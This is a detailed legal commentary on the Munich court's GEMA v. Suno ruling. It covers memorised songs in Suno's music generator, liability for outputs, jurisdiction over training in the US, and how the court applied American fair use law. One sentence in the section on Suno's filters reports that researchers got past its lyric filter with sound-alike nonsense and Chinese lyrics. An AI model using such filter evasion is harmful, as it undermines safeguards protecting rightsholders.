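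For both "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", the judges relied partly on the overall impression on the listener, such as a similar build-up or contrast between sections. This is in tension with *Mio*, under which the overall impression is not decisive. The tension doesn't affect the outcome for the songs with closely matching melodies.

GEMA describes the generated songs as "indistinguishable" from the originals. The judges found only that listeners could recognise the originals in the outputs, several of which they called simplified versions. GEMA had also argued that the outputs distorted the songs and so violated the writers' moral rights. The judges did not decide this because the other infringements already justified an injunction.

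### Why making available failed

The judges dismissed the claim that Suno infringed the right of making available, both for the offering of the model and for the outputs. Some summaries of the ruling wrongly report that Suno did infringe this right. The mistake is understandable because GEMA had put the words "making available" in the heading of its request about the model, and in the OpenAI case the same chamber had prohibited OpenAI from making song lyrics available in ChatGPT's answers.

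GEMA argued that users can access Suno's generator at any time because it is always online. The judges instead considered whether users could get a particular song at any time. They held that GEMA had not proved that every prompt gives access to the song, since one song had taken 176 identical prompts to generate.

The requirement that every prompt must work is strict, but another model could lead to a different result. If a generator returned "Daddy Cool" the first time anyone entered the lyrics, its provider could hardly rely on this part of the ruling.

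### Why communication to the public succeeded

The general right has two elements, an act of communication and a public. The judges found that Suno, in offering the model, performed an act of communication by giving users access to songs stored in the weights. In their view, the act was complete as soon as users had access, even if nobody ever retrieved one of the songs.

The judges found that there was a public because anyone with an internet connection can register with Suno for free. EU law also requires the public to be new, meaning people the rightsholder did not have in mind when allowing an earlier communication. The songs were already on YouTube, but the judges said that permission to show a work on one website does not extend to the users of another, let alone to the users of an AI model.

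Suno objected that the outputs had no public. Each recording goes to the user who requested it, and unless she publishes it, other people can hear it only if they have its exact web address. GEMA's testers may have been the only people who heard the six recordings before the lawsuit. The judges answered that a court must count everyone who can gain access to the same *work*, whether at once or one after another. This is a good answer because the work is the composition, so two users who receive different recordings of "Forever Young" have both heard the same work.

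Their argument from Suno's 2.2 million visitors in a month is weaker, because most of those visitors never enter the lyrics of "Atemlos durch die Nacht". If one in 10,000 had done so once, that would make about 220 prompts and, at one success in 176, roughly one recognisable recording in the month. Such a low number does not refute the finding, because people who could gain access count legally even if they never do. But it does show that the number of visitors is not enough on its own to support the finding.

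### Whether the two results fit together

The results for the outputs are consistent. A radio broadcast of "Big in Japan" communicates the song to the public even though listeners cannot choose when it plays. Similarly, a user who receives the song only after many attempts has still received it, though not at a time of her choosing.

The results on offering the model are harder to reconcile. A radio station transmits the song, while Suno transmits nothing until somebody enters a prompt that happens to work. The judges held that the mere possibility of access was enough for one right, even though they found the same unreliable access insufficient for the other.

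That is possible in principle because the general right is wider, but it needs a lower limit, and the judges did not set one. They also did not say how probable a song must be before a model contains it. GEMA's position on the outputs is safer on appeal because it does not depend on how the law treats a song that nobody has yet retrieved.

### Who makes the copy

Suno argued that the user was responsible for any infringement in the outputs. GEMA's testers had entered complete lyrics, a title and a genre, and had set out to obtain an infringing song. Suno said it merely provided software.

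German courts use concepts borrowed from criminal law to decide who is liable for infringing the reproduction right. The person who commits an act is the one who controls it, and the Federal Court of Justice has held that the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about. The Munich judges held that Suno controlled the copying because it had chosen the training songs, designed the model's architecture and trained the model, and was responsible for the memorisation. The user did not become the maker of the copy by pressing the button that starts the process.

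Who presses the button matters more in cases about internet radio recorders, which are services that record a broadcast for a customer. German law can treat that customer as the one who makes the copy. The judges distinguished Suno from these services because its model is not a recording device. The model supplied the music itself, whereas a recorder captures a programme that comes from somebody else. The judges also distinguished Suno from online sales platforms, which are not responsible for the content of sellers' offers.

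The court had taken the same approach to ChatGPT in the OpenAI case. Thyagarajan reported in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court refused to shift liability to users who had entered only simple prompts. Simmons & Simmons note that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal, so a higher court may review this reasoning before it considers Suno's case.

The judges left one exception, under which a provider could avoid liability if control passed to a user who provoked an output, for instance by repeatedly changing a prompt to steer the result. GEMA's testers had repeated identical prompts, which does not steer the result, so the judges called the prompts simple and open-ended.

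The testers plainly wanted a particular song, but they did not specify the music, and this is the better reason for holding Suno liable. Similarly, someone who asks a wedding band for "Daddy Cool" chooses the song but relies on the band to know the tune.

If the source of the tune matters most, how often a user edits the prompt should matter much less. A user who revises a prompt twenty times without describing the melody still gets the melody from Suno's weights, yet the judges' test might make her liable because of those revisions. Suno also lets users upload a recording as a starting point. A user who uploads "Forever Young" supplies the tune herself, and Suno would have a much better argument that she, not the model, determined what was copied. The court did not have to decide such a case.

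The court also did not decide what happens when users publish an infringing song. Suno grants its subscribers rights to use their songs commercially, but Suno cannot grant rights in Kristina Bach's melody. A subscriber who puts a recognisable version of the melody on a streaming service could also face a claim.

### Direct and indirect communication

EU law has separate rules on who communicates a work to the public. The Court of Justice treats some companies as intermediaries that help others to communicate works, and holds them liable only if further conditions are met. The most important are that the company plays a central role and acts deliberately, in full knowledge of the consequences. Suno argued that these conditions apply to everyone and that general awareness of possible infringements is not enough.

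The judges answered that Suno communicated the songs directly, so the further conditions did not apply. They then found that Suno met them anyway. Its role was central because users could obtain the songs only thanks to its choice of training data and its training. As evidence of knowledge, they listed several facts:

- Specialists had known about memorisation at least since Carlini and colleagues' study of language models in 2021.
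- YouTube videos explained step by step how to make cover versions with Suno. One title promised to turn famous songs into cash "LEGALLY!"
- Suno had deliberately circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher to get the training data.

The first two show that Suno had good reason to expect recognisable covers. They do not show that it knew its model had memorised these six songs, but the judges held that knowledge of particular works was unnecessary. The cipher is poor evidence on this point, because how a company obtains recordings does not indicate whether its model will reproduce them.

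Whether Suno counts as a direct communicator may therefore matter on appeal. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a video platform's general knowledge of illegal uploads does not by itself make the platform liable. But YouTube's users upload the songs, whereas Suno's own model generated the music its users received, and that difference supports the Munich court's approach.

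### Suno's filters and terms of use

Suno told the court that its filters reliably stop people from entering copyrighted lyrics word for word. It also restricts artist names, producers' audio signatures and uploaded recordings, and lets rightsholders report infringing songs. Its terms of use prohibit users from entering protected material or generating songs that could infringe other people's rights.

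GEMA replied that these measures were not yet in place when it sued in January 2025. In February 2025, a Reddit user was surprised that Suno had begun to return an error message when he entered original lyrics. The judges cited the post as evidence that people commonly used lyrics in this way. It is also consistent with GEMA's claim, because it suggests that Suno introduced or tightened the filter around the time of the lawsuit, although a single post cannot prove this.

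"Reliably" is doubtful for the later filter too, since Roh and colleagues got past it with sound-alike nonsense and with Chinese lyrics.

In their reasons on liability for the outputs, the judges did not assess how well the filters worked or what the terms of use prohibited, because on their view of the case they did not need to. Such precautions help an intermediary show that it did not deliberately assist other people's infringements, but they are no defence for a company that commits the infringement itself. An effective filter could still help Suno prevent new infringements.

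### Temporary copies

The outputs could also infringe the reproduction right in Germany, but only if someone made copies of them there. Suno keeps the finished recordings in the United States. But a German user can listen to a song while it is still being generated, and to make this possible Suno stores the song on a server in Germany. The user's device also makes a copy in its working memory.

Suno said that the copies on the German servers disappear automatically after a few minutes. It relied on section 44a of the Copyright Act, which permits transient or incidental copies that are an essential part of a technical process. The copies must also have no independent economic significance, and must serve either a lawful use of the work or its transmission in a network by an intermediary.

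The judges left open how long the copies lasted and refused the exception for two reasons. The first was that the copies had economic significance, because they spare users a wait of several minutes, which makes the service more attractive and so increases Suno's profits. This reasoning is too broad. Almost every temporary copy on the internet makes some service faster, and if that were enough, little would remain of the exception. Suno also earns its money from generating songs and does not sell the temporary copies separately.

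The second reason, that the copies served neither of the permitted purposes, is better. Suno was not passing on somebody else's data unchanged, and listening to the outputs was not a lawful use, because Suno had no permission to communicate the songs to the public. The result therefore depends on the finding about communication. If that finding were overturned on appeal, Suno could raise the exception again with a stronger argument.

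### The hosting defence

Suno's last defence was Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that store information provided by their users, such as video platforms and web hosts. These companies are not liable for illegal content they do not know about, provided they act quickly once they find out. Suno described itself as a platform for user-generated content.

The judges were not sure whether Article 6 applies to injunctions, but did not have to decide because they held that the outputs were Suno's own information. The Court of Justice protects hosts whose role is neutral, technical and passive, but Suno's model had created the recordings. Although GEMA's testers had provided the lyrics, this did not change the result because the case was about the music.

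Suno also pointed to a rule in Article 6 under which an online marketplace can lose protection if it presents a seller's product in a way that makes consumers think it comes from the marketplace. Suno inferred that other hosts keep their protection even when they adopt users' content as their own. The judges rejected this argument because the Court of Justice's test is whether a host played an active role, not whether it adopted the content.

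Suno also runs a streaming service where users can publish their songs for others to hear, and there it looks more like a host. GEMA did not sue over that service. If it did, Suno could argue that users chose to publish the songs and that it only stored them, but this would be harder to argue because Suno's model also made the music.

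## Why a Munich court could judge training done in the United States

Suno objected to a Munich court judging the copies it had made in the United States to train its model, but never disputed that the court could judge what it had done in Germany. Before the judges could decide whether the American copies were lawful, they had to settle separately whether they could hear the claim, whether GEMA could bring it, and which country's law applied. A German court can have jurisdiction over an act and still have to judge it under American law, as happened here.

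### From local venue to international jurisdiction

A court usually hears copyright claims against a foreign company only over what the company did in the court's own country. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which lets people sue where a wrong took place, would also have limited the Munich court to acts in Germany.

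Whether the Munich court had jurisdiction over Suno depended on German law, because the EU's regulation on jurisdiction did not help GEMA against a company based outside the EU, and no treaty covers the point. Germany has no general statute on when its courts may hear cases against such companies, so the courts rely on venue rules, which determine whether a case belongs in, say, Munich or Hamburg. Under a doctrine called dual functionality, a venue rule that points to a German court also gives that court international jurisdiction.

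GEMA relied on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, a venue rule that applies only to collecting societies. Under its first paragraph, a society's infringement claims go to the court where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. Under the second, if several disputes with the same infringer belong in different courts, the society may bring all its claims in any one of them.

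The Munich court's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suno offered its generator throughout Germany, including Munich, so the court could hear the claims about infringements in Germany.
2. The training copies were a further infringement by the same company in a different place.
3. The second paragraph lets GEMA bring both sets of claims in Munich.
4. Because a venue rule also determines international jurisdiction, it does not matter that the other place is abroad.

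The law firm SKW Schwarz points out that the infringer has to be the same but the infringing acts can differ. The judges said they would have had no jurisdiction without at least one infringement in Germany. But this requirement is easy to meet, because at the jurisdiction stage a claimant only has to allege facts that would amount to an infringement. The court's reading also doesn't limit the rule to the United States, so if Suno had trained a model in Japan too, GEMA could presumably have added that claim.

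### The travelling concert organiser

The rule comes from a dispute about live music. When someone performed music without permission, courts in Berlin used to treat the collecting society's seat as the place of infringement, so an organiser could face a lawsuit far from where the performance took place. According to the judgment, the government's explanatory memorandum of 1962 proposed to end this by having the courts at the place of the performance hear such cases.

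That made it difficult for the societies to sue an organiser who moved from town to town without paying. The organiser might have committed an infringement in each town, and the society would have had to sue in each. The second paragraph let the society choose one court for all its claims against the organiser. When a new Act replaced the old one in 2016, the legislature made only editorial changes to the provision.

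The rule therefore began partly as a protection against collecting societies. Applied internationally, it lets GEMA sue an American company in Germany over copies made in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog attributes the rule to a German policy of favouring authors, and compares it with a French provision that lets composers of film music bring certain claims in France. That explanation fits the statute's second paragraph better than its first. The blog also lists the society's seat as a place where it can sue, but the statute names the infringer's seat, and the legislature wanted to move away from suits at the society's seat.

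### Suno's objections

Suno argued that the second paragraph only lets a society choose among courts that already have international jurisdiction. LG München I replied that the wording contains no such condition and does not require every infringement to have happened in Germany.

That is correct, but the paragraph applies only when different courts have jurisdiction under the first paragraph. A German statute can give jurisdiction to a court in Hamburg but not to one in Boston, because American courts get their jurisdiction from American law. The judges did not discuss this objection. They could have replied that German courts already apply German jurisdiction rules hypothetically to foreign courts when deciding whether to recognise a foreign judgment. Even so, the objection is one of Suno's better arguments for an appeal.

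Lutzi (2026), in *Muscles from Munich*, discussed the provision the day after the hearing, on a blog about private international law. He thought it was clearly meant to divide cases among German courts, but saw nothing in the wording that ruled out an international reading. He also asked whether there were "different courts" at all, since training may take place in only one location. He answered that other infringements by the same company, such as streaming outputs in Germany, should count, and the judges reasoned the same way.

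Suno argued from the provision's purpose that lawmakers in the 1960s had been thinking of purely German cases. The judges answered that the memorandum mentions the travelling organiser only as an example and that the legislature deliberately wrote the rule in general terms. This shows that the rule covers more than concerts, but the judges cite nothing in the memorandum to show that anyone meant it to apply abroad. Their better, practical point is that one trial avoids examining the same technology twice, because both sets of claims involve the same model.

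The judges also cited Lutzi's post, but selectively. Lutzi had written that an international reading would create a "clearly exorbitant" forum for German collecting societies, meaning one that reaches further than other countries would normally accept. He added that the societies' special position might justify it. German law regulates them closely and requires them, for example, to license on appropriate terms. The judges adopted this justification and concluded that the jurisdiction was not excessive, without mentioning that Lutzi had called it exorbitant. The justification is only partly convincing. A society that must license everyone on appropriate terms has some claim to an easy way of suing those who don't take a licence, but this does not explain why an American company should have to defend a lawsuit in Munich over copies it made in America.

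Suno also relied on a general principle that courts must interpret narrowly any exception to the rule that defendants are sued in their home country. The judges said the decisions Suno cited contain no such principle. They were wrong about at least one, *Kalfelis* (1988), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that such exceptions call for a restrictive interpretation. The judges could have answered instead that *Kalfelis* concerned a European convention that does not apply to an American defendant.

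### International law and comity

Suno argued that the court would violate international law by hearing the claim. The judges distinguished between a state's power to make rules, to decide cases and to enforce judgments. Only enforcement is strictly confined to a state's own territory. For the other two, a genuine link with the state is enough, such as effects within its borders, harm to its citizens or a threat to its important interests.

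The judges chose the last of these, known as the protective principle. This was odd, because states usually invoke that principle against threats such as espionage or the counterfeiting of their currency. Their only explanation was that section 131 makes it easier for collecting societies to enforce rights. They would have done better to rely on effects in Germany, where people used the trained model, or on the nationality of most of the songwriters. They later said that the case would have a sufficient connection with Germany if the law required one, because GEMA is based there, most of the writers are German, and the infringements in the two countries are closely related.

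*Throwing comity to the wind, German court rules that U.S. company Suno* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) calls this part of the ruling "stunning" and accuses the court of ignoring comity, the respect courts show for other countries' laws and courts. American judges can decline a case that belongs elsewhere, but German judges have no general discretion to do so once a statute gives them jurisdiction.

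American courts have also applied foreign copyright law. In 1998, a federal appeals court allowed the music publisher Boosey & Hawkes to sue Disney in New York under the laws of at least 18 other countries, over videos of *Fantasia* that contained Stravinsky's music. But Disney was an American company being sued in its own country. The Munich case is unusual because the court judged a foreign company's conduct abroad, and GEMA needed section 131 for that.

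### Why other rightsholders cannot use this route

Section 131 mentions only collecting societies and the rights they manage. As Bristows notes, other rightsholders, such as music publishers and record labels, therefore cannot use the special forum. To use it, a publisher or label would have to find a collecting society that manages the right in question. If Kristina Bach had sued Suno herself in Munich, the court could have judged the copies in Germany, but this provision would not have let it judge the training in the United States.

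Section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure might offer another basis for jurisdiction. It lets anyone sue a foreign defendant where the defendant has property in Germany, although the Federal Court of Justice also requires a sufficient connection between the case and Germany. GEMA pleaded it as a fallback. Suno replied that section 131 gives exclusive jurisdiction and so displaces section 23. The judges did not have to decide whether GEMA could have used section 23. A songwriter suing alone under that section would also have to show that Suno has property in Germany.

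### The agreements that let GEMA sue

Even if the court had jurisdiction, GEMA's claims could succeed only if it held the rights. GEMA said its ordinary contracts with songwriters already covered AI, but it also had supplementary agreements made for this dispute. These gave it exclusive AI rights and allowed it to pursue past infringements.

Suno argued that the agreements were unfair standard terms. According to Munich Regional Court I, German law does not let judges review the fairness of the main bargain in a contract, only whether its terms are clear and not hidden or surprising. The writers knew what they were granting, because they had signed specifically so that GEMA could sue over these infringements. This reasoning is convincing for the six songs, but it leaves open whether GEMA's ordinary contracts would let it sue over the rest of its repertoire. GEMA may need similar agreements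 first.

The three versions of the agreement for "Mambo No. 5" differed on how to divide the proceeds. One referred to GEMA's usual distribution plan, one provided for equal thirds, and one did not address the matter. The judges held that the agreement was still valid and that interpretation would have to determine which provision applied.

Frank Farian's signature raised a harder question, because he had died. His daughter and a long-time adviser signed under a power of attorney he had made in 2022, before a heart operation, for a time when he could no longer manage his own affairs. Suno disputed that it covered signing this agreement after his death. The judges held that death was one of the "other reasons" mentioned in the document, and another clause kept the power valid after death. They also relied on the adviser's testimony that Farian had wanted the two of them to look after his music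 after he died. The adviser was testifying about his own authority, but the document's text supports him.

### The missing co-author

Suno had a stronger objection concerning "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", which the judges accepted. Under German law, co-authors must exploit a joint work together. Frank Mertens had not signed, so Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd could not give GEMA exclusive rights in either song.

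They nevertheless read the attempted transfer as permission for GEMA to sue. A co-author who could seek an injunction alone can also authorise someone else to seek it, provided that person has a legitimate interest of their own. GEMA had one because it manages the writers' rights and earns money from licensing them. To be safe, Gold and Lloyd had also signed an explicit authorisation shortly before the hearing of 9 March 2026. German law allows such an authorisation until the hearing ends, so GEMA's right to seek an injunction in Germany looks secure.

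GEMA's right to sue is less secure for the training in America. The judges relied on *Tempo Music Investments v. Miley Cyrus* (2025), in which a Californian court let an investment company sue over a Bruno Mars song after it acquired one co-writer's share. But Tempo had acquired part of the copyright, whereas the Munich judges had held that GEMA received only permission to sue. They did not address this difference. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the federal appeals court for the western states held that someone with only a right to sue cannot bring a copyright claim. GEMA could reply that German procedure determines who may sue on someone else's behalf in a German court.

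### ICE and the Harry Fox Agency

Suno also suggested that GEMA had given its rights to partner organisations, so that only they could sue. One was International Copyright Enterprise (ICE), which licenses the online repertoires of GEMA and its British and Swedish counterparts to music services across Europe. The judges held that ICE represents the rights but does not own them, so GEMA could still sue.

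The other partner was the Harry Fox Agency, an American organisation that handles licences for copying music. Suno assumed that GEMA had given the agency full control of the online rights in the United States. GEMA answered that the agency only passes on licensing offers, which publishers and collecting societies can choose to accept. The agency then grants the licence on GEMA's behalf, GEMA said. The judges accepted this and found nothing in GEMA's yearbook, which Suno had filed, to support Suno's assumption.

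Suno asked the court to order GEMA to produce all the underlying contracts. The judges refused because the supplementary agreements were sufficient and Suno could only guess at what GEMA had agreed with its partners. The lack of American-style discovery, which had kept GEMA from inspecting Suno's training data, hurt Suno here.

### Which country's law applies

Suno also argued that a Munich court had no jurisdiction to assess fair use, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. But once the judges had accepted the claim about the American copies, they could hardly avoid assessing fair use. For infringements of intellectual property, Article 8 of the EU's Rome II Regulation applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, which may differ from the country where they sue. GEMA wanted to stop copying in the United States,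 so American law applied to that claim and German law to the other three.

Under the regulation, a court may have to apply the law of any country, including one outside the EU. Suno used this principle to argue that the Munich court lacked jurisdiction, but the judges rightly answered that it determines which law applies, not which court hears the case. Their decision to hear the American claim did not extend German copyright law to the United States.

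Even so, American law did not govern every part of the training claim:

| Question about the training in the US | Law the court applied |
|---|---|
| May the Munich court hear the claim? | German |
| Did the writers' contracts give GEMA the rights? | German |
| Who may sue for infringement of an American copyright? | US |
| Are the songs protected, and did the copying infringe? | US |
| What remedies are available? | US |
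| Has a party proved a disputed fact? | German |

German law governed the contracts under another EU regulation, Rome I. If the parties have not chosen a law, the law that generally applies is that of the home country of the party whose performance defines the contract. The judges said this party was GEMA, because a collecting society must actively exploit the rights it receives. They had also found that the model had memorised the songs, and the German rules of evidence let them use that finding in the American part of the case.

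Lutzi had thought the court might first settle only jurisdiction and then ask an expert about American law. Instead, the judges researched American law themselves and decided the whole claim.

In slides for a copyright symposium in March, Welp (2026) linked section 131 to a complaint that European AI developers are at a disadvantage because companies can download works onto American servers. The provision only partly reduces that disadvantage. It lets a German collecting society challenge the copying in Munich, but a developer that trains in America can still rely on fair use there, while one that trains in Germany has to rely on the narrower exception for text and data mining.

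## How the court applied American fair use law

Suno defended its training copies as fair use, but the Munich judges decided all four statutory factors against it. They accepted that training a music model can be fair use, although the title of SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) gives the impression that they ruled against AI training in general. They rejected the defence for the six songs in this case because Suno's generator had produced recordings substantially similar to them.

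### How a German court finds out foreign law

Under section 293 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, judges who have to apply foreign law must find out for themselves what it is. They must consider how courts in that country apply the statute as well as what it says. They may appoint an expert or do their own research, and may take cost and speed into account.

Munich Regional Court I refused Suno's request for an expert on American law. It worked mainly from the copyright statute, the decisions the parties had filed and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. The judges said that where foreign practice gives no guidance, a German court must interpret the foreign law itself.

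This refusal is easier to defend than the refusal to appoint a technical expert, since judges are trained to read statutes and precedents. The judges discussed two American rulings on fair use in AI training, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but not *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, in which a Delaware court rejected the defence in February 2025. That ruling would have helped GEMA, and an American specialist might have pointed it out.

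The claim under American law concerned Suno's downloads, conversions and backups. The judges did not decide whether the songs in the model's weights are also copies under that law, so the claim does not depend on the answer.

### What *Bartz* and *Kadrey* decided

Two judges of the federal court for Northern California ruled within two days of each other in June 2025. In both cases, authors had sued a company for training a language model on their books without permission.

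In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models was highly transformative and a fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought for an internal library. But Anthropic had also put pirated books in that library, which he ruled was not fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. The parties later settled.

Alsup assumed, as the authors alleged, that the trained models kept compressed copies of the books. This did not defeat fair use, because the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users. If it had, he wrote, they "would have a different case".

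In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but reluctantly. He thought training on protected books would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing texts and leave people with less reason to write. The authors lost because they had no evidence of this. Contreras (2026), a law professor in Utah, calls this fair use "due to poor lawyering". Meta's model reproduced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books, even in response to prompts designed to extract them.

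The Munich judges distinguished both cases on the same ground. Neither group of authors had shown infringing outputs, while GEMA had filed six.

### Purpose and character of the use

Under the first factor, a court considers why and how the defendant used the work, and whether the use was commercial. A transformative use has a further purpose or a different character from the original. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court treated this difference as a matter of degree and said courts must weigh it against the commercial nature of the use. If a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, the factor usually counts against fair use unless something else justifies the copying.

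Suno said it had copied the songs to build software completely different in character from the songs. It argued that infringing outputs, if there were any, were extremely rare and could not change that purpose.

The judges considered the objective purpose of Suno's use rather than Suno's intent. People listen to the generated recordings just as they listen to the originals, and Suno lets users save and publish them. The judges said this differed from American cases that allow search engines to show thumbnails of photographs, because thumbnails only direct people to the website with the original. Suno's use was also commercial, since Suno offers full access only to subscribers.

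The weakness of this reasoning is that the judges assessed a different use from the one GEMA complained about. *Warhol* requires a court to look at the specific use the copyright owner complains about. GEMA's American claim was about copying for training, and the judges wrote that the outputs were only evidence for that claim. Suno made the training copies to build a generator that people can use for any kind of song, but the judges treated the purpose of six recordings as the purpose of the training.

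The Munich judges also treated Suno's circumvention of YouTube's rolling cipher as bad faith and counted it against the company. They relied on *Harper & Row* (1985), in which a magazine had used a stolen manuscript. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found it justifiable to doubt whether bad faith matters to fair use. The Munich judges cite that decision on other points, but not on bad faith.

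### Nature of the songs

The second factor gives creative works more protection than factual ones. Suno relied on the *Google Books* decision of 2015, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books and make them searchable. Suno also argued that the songs had been published long ago and that this should count in its favour.

The judges said that pop songs are at the core of what copyright protects. They followed Judge Chhabria in distinguishing the case from *Google Books*, because Google's search tool worked regardless of how a book was written, while a model learns from how authors express themselves. A work's publication status matters only if the work is unpublished, because copying an unpublished work is hardly ever fair.

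Suno's best reply is that it sought to learn the unprotected conventions of disco or synth-pop, not the melodies. American courts have accepted a similar argument from software companies. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a game maker had copied Sega's programs to learn how to make games for Sega's console. The Munich judges said the outputs showed that Suno had taken more than ideas.

They were right about this factor, but it rarely decides a case. Both Californian judges counted it in the authors' favour and still found fair use.

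### Amount copied

The third factor is how much of the work the defendant took, judged against the purpose of the copying. Copying a whole work can be fair if the purpose requires it and the public never sees the copy. Google scanned entire books but showed a searcher at most three snippets, each about an eighth of a page. It permanently blocked one page in ten and showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks.

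The judges rejected Suno's argument that excerpts are not enough for training, both because users could hear the songs in the outputs and because Suno had not shown that it needed these six songs in particular.

The second reason is doubtful under American law. Google did not have to show that its search engine needed any particular novel. Chhabria accepted the copying of whole books because language models perform better when they train on good material.

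Music publishers are nevertheless making a similar argument in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California lawsuit about song lyrics. Anthropic says it has no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers answer that this defeats its fair use defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). An American judge may therefore have to decide whether the Munich court was right on this point.

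### Harm to the market

The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court held that a court must also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did.

GEMA defined the market as music for listening, including streaming, downloads, radio and television. It did not rely on a market for AI training licences, so the judges disregarded Suno's lengthy arguments about such a market.

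Suno argued that German procedure required GEMA to disclose its licence income and show that the songs were earning less. The judges held that the burden of proof follows the law that governs the claim, in this case American law. Under that law, fair use is a defence, so the defendant must prove that its copying does no substantial harm to the market. Chhabria had applied the same rule in the case against Meta, but Meta had presented evidence that its model did no harm, so the authors suing it needed evidence of their own.

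Suno denied that the outputs resembled the songs, pointed to the number of prompts GEMA had needed, and said that its users do not use the generator to listen to music. GEMA filed a post by one of Suno's investors, who had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was fed up with a streaming service. One investor's post is weak evidence about millions of users, but Suno had presented no evidence for its claim about them.

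The judges again relied on the generator's 2.2 million visitors in a month. They considered the effect on the market significant even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts produced something substantially similar to an original.

One in four would mean 550,000 recordings a month, and one in 176 would mean 12,500, but only if every visitor entered the lyrics of one of the six songs. A recording also harms the market only if somebody listens to it instead of something that pays the songwriter. A person who wants to hear "Atemlos durch die Nacht" can stream it in seconds and has little reason to submit the same prompt dozens of times.

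The judges also quoted the US Copyright Office, which has written that a model's copies can replace sales if they are "readily accessible by end users". A song that may take 176 attempts to generate is not readily accessible. The judges had used the same number to reject GEMA's making-available claim.

GEMA has a better argument about cover versions. Songwriters earn money when somebody releases a cover, and anyone who wants to sell one has good reason to try a prompt many times. Under *Campbell*, courts must also consider the market for new versions of a work. The judges mentioned the YouTube tutorials on making covers with Suno, but based their conclusion on the number of visitors.

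### Whether an infringing output makes the training unfair

The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three cases.

| | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *GEMA v. Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | GEMA |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | GEMA |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | GEMA |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta | GEMA |
| Similar outputs in evidence | None | Excerpts of up to 50 words and punctuation marks | Six recordings |

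It isn't obvious that an infringing output should make the training copies unfair. A copyright owner can sue over the output itself, as GEMA did under German law. An American court could order a developer to stop generating recognisable songs and still treat the training as lawful.

Alsup's remark in *Bartz* fits this view at least as well as it fits the Munich ruling. He wrote that infringing outputs would make "a different case", and added that the authors "could bring such a case" if the outputs ever did infringe. He may have meant a separate lawsuit over the outputs, but the Munich judges took him to mean that he would have judged the training differently.

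*Kadrey* supports them more clearly. Chhabria listed three ways training could harm the market for a book, and the first was that the model reproduces the book or something very similar. If Meta's model could do that, he wrote, people would read its outputs instead of the book. He considered this as part of whether the training was fair, not as a separate wrong.

*Google Books* supports the same conclusion. The appeals court accepted Google's scanning partly because a searcher could not piece together a substitute for a book "even after long extended effort". GEMA also made a long effort, using 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", but it succeeded. Suno's complaint about the number of prompts is therefore weaker under American law than it first appears.

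But none of these decisions established that one similar output is enough. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in a brief for a New York lawsuit against OpenAI that courts should judge how transformative a language model is by its outputs "under realistic conditions" (Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). Applied to Suno, his standard would have required the Munich judges to ask how often ordinary users get a recognisable song. The Californian judges did not face this problem, because one had no infringing outputs before him and the other had only short excerpts. No American decision the Munich judges cited settles what happens when persistent testing produces a whole song but ordinary use rarely does.

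According to Musicologize's *The GEMA v Suno verdict dropped today*, the earlier American cases come out the other way if a court decides that a model has memorised a work and can reproduce it. The ability to reproduce the work matters more than memorisation, since Judge Alsup found fair use even though he assumed that the models had retained the books. Memorisation matters in the Munich case mainly because it connects the outputs to the training. If the prompts or chance had produced the melodies, the outputs would not be evidence of the purpose of the training copies.

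The ruling is easiest to accept if read as a separate decision about each song. Fair use concerns a particular use of a particular work, so training could be fair for a million songs and unfair for six. As under the European exception, a developer learns which songs are a problem only after training, but it can reduce the risk by filtering outputs. In *Bartz*, Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text. Suno also pointed to its filters, but the judges gave it no credit for them because GEMA had obtained infringing recordings.

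### The requests by GEMA's own staff

Suno also argued that the outputs could not infringe because GEMA itself had produced and authorised them. The judges answered that GEMA's claim under American law concerned the training copies, and nobody disputed that Suno had made those.

American law on test purchases also helps GEMA. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait studio hired an investigator to order copies of its photographs from a photo lab. A federal appeals court held that the lab had infringed, even though the studio's own investigator had requested the copies.

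Who asked for the recordings matters more for market harm. GEMA's testers were not going to pay for a stream of "Big in Japan", so their recordings replaced no sales. The recordings are evidence of what the generator can produce, but not of how customers use it. The YouTube tutorials are evidence that people tried to make covers, but not that anyone obtained any of the six songs' melodies.

Suno could probably have filled this gap by searching its own records for prompts containing the lyrics of the six songs and telling the court how many it found. It had the burden of proof but gave no figure. That omission is a better reason for deciding the fourth factor against Suno than the court's arithmetic.

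### American rulings and pending cases

The most important American decision since the Munich ruling is the appeal in *ROSS*. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. It trained the engine on about 25,000 memos written by contractors, who used Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. The Delaware trial court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

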